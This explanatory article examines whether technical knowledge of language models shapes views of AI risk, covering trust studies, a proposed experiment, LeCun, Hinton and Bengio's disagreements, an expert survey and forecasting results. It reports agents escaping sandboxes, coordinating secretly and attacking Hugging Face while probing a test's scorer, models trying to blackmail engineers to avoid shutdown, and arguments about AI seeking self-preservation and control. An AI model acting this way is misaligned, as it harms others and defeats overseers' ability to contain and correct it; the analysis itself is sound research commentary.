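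The demonstration was meant to reveal random sampling, but when the ten answers agreed, some people trusted the model more. One participant thought the agreement meant the model might be drawing on "a reliable source or database". Searchlight found the same misconception, that the model looks things up, in 45 percent of its respondents.

Agreement can also mislead. In one of the questions, the model had to work out which of three women from different families has an elder brother. Keira, the eldest child in her family, has a brother, and so does Clarissa, the youngest in hers. Olive is also a youngest child, but she has a sister.

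The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest. A user who went by the majority would have chosen the wrong woman. Swoopes and colleagues warn against relying on consistency alone. People who see ten answers at once learn that the model's answers vary, but they need to know more about its errors to interpret the variation.

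### What nobody has measured

Chen's team and Swoopes's team measured trust, reliance and how much people attribute a mind to a model. Neither asked people how likely they think AI is to cause serious harm. The closest item is the rating for "having intentions", but it doesn't show how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A person may believe that a model has no intentions and still expect it to help a criminal build a weapon, or to do great damage while pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

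*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a later experiment with health advice, has a similar gap. Some participants read about the risks of language models, while others also read about the mechanism behind each risk. The experiment is well designed to show what an explanation adds to a warning, but it measures trust and confidence in decisions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. The audience's median estimate of the probability of extreme harm, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less.

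So such estimates can change a lot over a single evening. But all the participants had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard about something else. Some may have given the answer they thought the speakers wanted. People who knew the subject changed their estimates less, but this doesn't prove that knowledge makes someone harder to persuade, because they may have heard the arguments earlier and changed their minds then. The talk was also about the risk, not specifically about how a transformer works.

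Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they taught randomly chosen non-specialists the mechanism and then asked them to estimate the probability of serious harm. A suitable experiment would need at least four groups, each given a lesson of the same length.

| Lesson | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The history of a technology other than AI | Shows how people answer after a lesson that has nothing to do with AI |
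| Attention and next-word prediction | Tests the usual short explanation |
| The same, plus post-training, tools, and the fact that nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line | Tests a fuller explanation |
| Severe risks from AI | Shows whether a short lesson can change the answers at all |

The idea for the last group comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey experiment that compares descriptions of AI systems in human-like terms with plain ones. Its "Doomsday" group reads articles about large-scale risks. If even those articles leave opinions unchanged, a null result in the other groups is only weak evidence of no effect.

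An experiment on teaching the mechanism needs to test two explanations separately because they could have opposite effects. People may find a chatbot less threatening if they learn only that it predicts the next word, but more threatening if they also learn that its makers can't work out how it will behave by examining its weights. If the two lessons were mixed, researchers could find no average change even if both had changed people's minds.

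Participants would estimate the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, of specific events by a given date, such as an AI system causing more than a thousand deaths within ten years. They would also say which rules they support. A short quiz would check whether they had understood the lesson. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted; Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of their videos.

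The number of people needed depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ between the average estimates of two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates. If σ is 30 percentage points, a plausible value for answers that range from 0 to 100, a difference of 10 points requires about 140 people per group, slightly fewer than Chen and colleagues had in their second study. A difference of 5 points requires about 560. Four groups of that size come to roughly 2,250 people, about as many as Searchlight surveyed.

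## Researchers who know the architecture and disagree about the danger

Knowing how a transformer works does not settle how dangerous AI is, since the people who know it best disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind every large language model. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity. LeCun is not worried about that "at all", as Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

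### The reasons they give

LeCun's argument from the design of language models is mainly about what they can achieve. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that they are a dead end for superintelligence (AI smarter than people) because they are limited to language and lack an understanding of the physical world. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) summarises the interview. This objection is broader than his formula for errors that multiply with length. Even if it is correct, a system may do serious damage without being smarter than people.

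LeCun also expects other designs to succeed where language models fail. He says systems based on V-JEPA, a version of his JEPA design, can plan, reason and keep a lasting memory. His objection to language models gives no reason to think that a superintelligence built on one of these other designs would be safe.

LeCun's reasons for not worrying about recent incidents concern how people and institutions handle AI, and he doesn't mention the architecture. He told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Este un dezastru”. Pionierul AI care a primit „Nobelul” informaticii avertizează*, reports that he also considers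 openly sharing AI research the safest course.

Hinton is worried about how AI systems might pursue their goals. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* describes his example of an AI system told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to do this by eliminating people. A more intelligent one might understand that the person who gave the instruction wanted to make life better. But Hinton thinks greater intelligence brings another danger, because the system can create its own subgoals. It may need to keep running to finish its task, and it may take control away from people because "that's the way to get stuff done".

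When Hinton disagreed with LeCun by name in July 2025, he pointed to the behaviour of language models, which he said had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). This argument doesn't depend on attention or on predicting the next token.

Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20 percent within 20 years on that occasion, and at 10 to 20 percent in September 2026. NDTV Profit reports in *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* that he called the later figure more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. He uses the number to convey that the risk is serious. He told *The Guardian* that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

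Hinton also blames institutions. He believes the heads of the big AI companies understand the risks but would "rather have the money", a remark TechRadar quotes in *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. He wants independent bodies to test advanced systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) gives the most technical explanation of the three, based on how models are trained. He starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so the patterns it reproduces carry those goals. Reinforcement learning then makes actions that achieve a goal more likely, and a larger model that trains for longer gets better at finding such actions. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so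 a model may come to act as if it wanted them even though nobody asked it to. He adds that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism and don't imply consciousness.

On Bengio's account, a different kind of network trained the same way should have the same problem, while a transformer trained differently might not. His non-profit, LawZero, is working on another training method. In an interview, he compared the current method to rewarding drivers for arriving early and then putting up speed detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

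Better training would not remove all of Bengio's worries, because people could still use obedient AI systems against one another. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compares the problem to nuclear weapons and calls for treaties and democratic safeguards.

The three also question other people's motives. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and he named effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has given much attention to risks from AI. Hinton notes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sees no chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 and also profits from selling more chips. Critics of the AI companies suspect that they want regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Bengio answers that slowing down voluntarily would cost the companies enormous sums, according to the Bulgarian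 newspaper Standart's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*. LeCun and Bengio also have interests, since both now lead organisations that work on alternatives to today's AI systems. Such interests are a good reason to check an argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

### Two explanations of one attack

LeCun and Bengio disagree about the Hugging Face attack. LeCun says the agents did what people had asked, while Bengio says that agents in the recent incidents coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified".

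METR, which measures time horizons, investigated the attack and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration …* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

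LeCun is right that the agents were still working on their test and that better containment would have stopped them. But "exactly" is too strong, because OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company. The agents' interest in the scoring program fits Bengio's explanation, because reinforcement learning rewards a high score however the model gets it. But one case can't establish that explanation, and the explanation is compatible with LeCun's complaint about the sandboxes.

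The two differ more about the future. If engineers can always build containment that works, incidents like this one are failures of security. If agents come to find gaps faster than engineers can close them, even careful companies will eventually lose control. The attention formula doesn't help decide between these possibilities, but tests of how well containment holds as models become more capable would.

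### A survey of 111 experts

Three famous researchers may not be typical. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a larger group about the beliefs behind their views on risk. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.

Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10 percent of them, 111 people, took part. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply, so the survey results are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

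Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures that fit a model to data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Graphs showing how uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |
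| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
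| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field writes in his summary that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But his detailed results show that 21 percent knew the concept at least fairly well, while others knew a little about it or had only heard the term.

None of the eight concepts is about transformers, so the survey measures general knowledge of machine learning, which participants rated themselves. The participants most concerned about AI were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts than the others. This counts against the idea that more machine learning knowledge makes people more worried, but it is only weak evidence that such knowledge reassures them, because many of the most concerned had specialised in safety instead.

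The participants also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the results for six statements:

| Statement | All who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
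|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
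| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first statement, that existing methods could produce AGI, is the closest to a judgement about architecture. Safety researchers were more inclined than academics to agree with it, which may be one reason they are more worried. But 77 percent of all participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 27 percent agreed with the first statement. At least half of the sample therefore supported concern without agreeing that existing methods could produce AGI. They may expect new methods, or catastrophes that don't require AGI.

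Safety researchers and academics disagreed much more about whether people can always switch a system off than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. Their averages differ by 1.64 points on the first question and by 0.36 on the second. LeCun and Bengio likewise differ most over whether people can keep such systems under control.

### Two clusters of belief

Field looked for answers that went together and found two clusters, one for the view of AI as a controllable tool and one for the view of it as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. In the second, people who thought that AIs will have self-preservation drives also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

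The clusters group statements, so they don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. At least 20 percent of the experts agreed with statements from different clusters, since 43 percent called the risks overstated and 77 percent wanted researchers to be concerned about them.

People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals, again compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a modest negative correlation (−0.23) with the view that risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view.

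Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The causation could just as plausibly run the other way, because someone who already worries about AI is more likely to read about scalable oversight. Most of the safety researchers in the survey also came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded it, and they may have learned the terms and the worries together.

There were also apparently only seven safety researchers, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. If one of them had answered 1 instead of 5 when asked whether existing methods can produce AGI, the average would have dropped from 3.57 to 3.00.

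We can estimate how much these seven people affect the comparison on switching systems off. About 26 participants knew scalable oversight well, and 15 percent of them, or four people, agreed. None of the seven can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 means their ratings add up to 9, and a single rating of 4 would bring the total to at least 10. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out raises the share who agreed from 15 percent to 21 percent (4 of 19), which is still below 41 percent.

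Field also tried to change people's minds. He randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts: a summary of alignment worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of the near future, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether learning the safety arguments has a moderate effect.

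### Which forecasters were nearer

Surveys show what people believe, but not whether their knowledge makes them right. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 allows a partial check. In it, 80 experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

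The debate hardly brought the experts and the superforecasters closer on the danger from AI. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI test results, and progress was faster than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

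| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the superforecasters' on all four questions. Under the same logarithmic loss used in pre-training, where lower is better, the experts averaged 1.55 and the superforecasters 2.60. Neither group did well on the Olympiad question, where even the experts thought the result very unlikely. The four questions are not independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models affected all of them.

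Technical knowledge may explain the experts' lead, but the climate questions suggest another explanation.

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median forecast | Superforecasters' median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Here the experts did worse than the superforecasters, again because they expected faster progress. Experts may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would help them when it advances quickly and hurt them when it doesn't. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a simple rule that assumes no change or one that extends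 the current trend.

The tournament also didn't test knowledge of architecture directly. The institute chose experts in fields relevant to existential risk, and someone can be an expert on AI risk without having trained a transformer. A better test would compare the forecasts of people who build language models with those of AI specialists who don't.

### From accuracy to risk

The institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens the case for trusting the experts' greater worry about extinction because their forecasts of AI progress were closer. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not differ notably from the rest on whether humanity will survive. However, the accuracy scores included questions about energy and weapons, so accuracy on AI alone could still be more closely linked to views on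 AI risk.

Forecasts of extinction are very hard to score. Nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3 percent gets a loss of 0.030 and a forecast of 0.38 percent gets 0.004, although the first forecast is eight times the second. That difference in loss is tiny compared with the gap of about 1.04 on the four AI questions.

### The newer panel

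In November 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy roughly once a month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

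These dates are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. A forecaster who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent (half of 80 percent).

The superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts, by three years. In the 2022 tournament they were more sceptical, giving a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 percent. The current forecasts use a different definition of AGI, so we can't measure how far either group has moved.

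The panel's long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but its experts seem to be repeating the earlier mistake. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research …* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This finding doesn't show whether the superforecasters were more accurate. The next questions from the 2022 tournament, including the one about Bostrom, resolve in 2030 and should show whether the experts' lead on AI lasts beyond those four test results.
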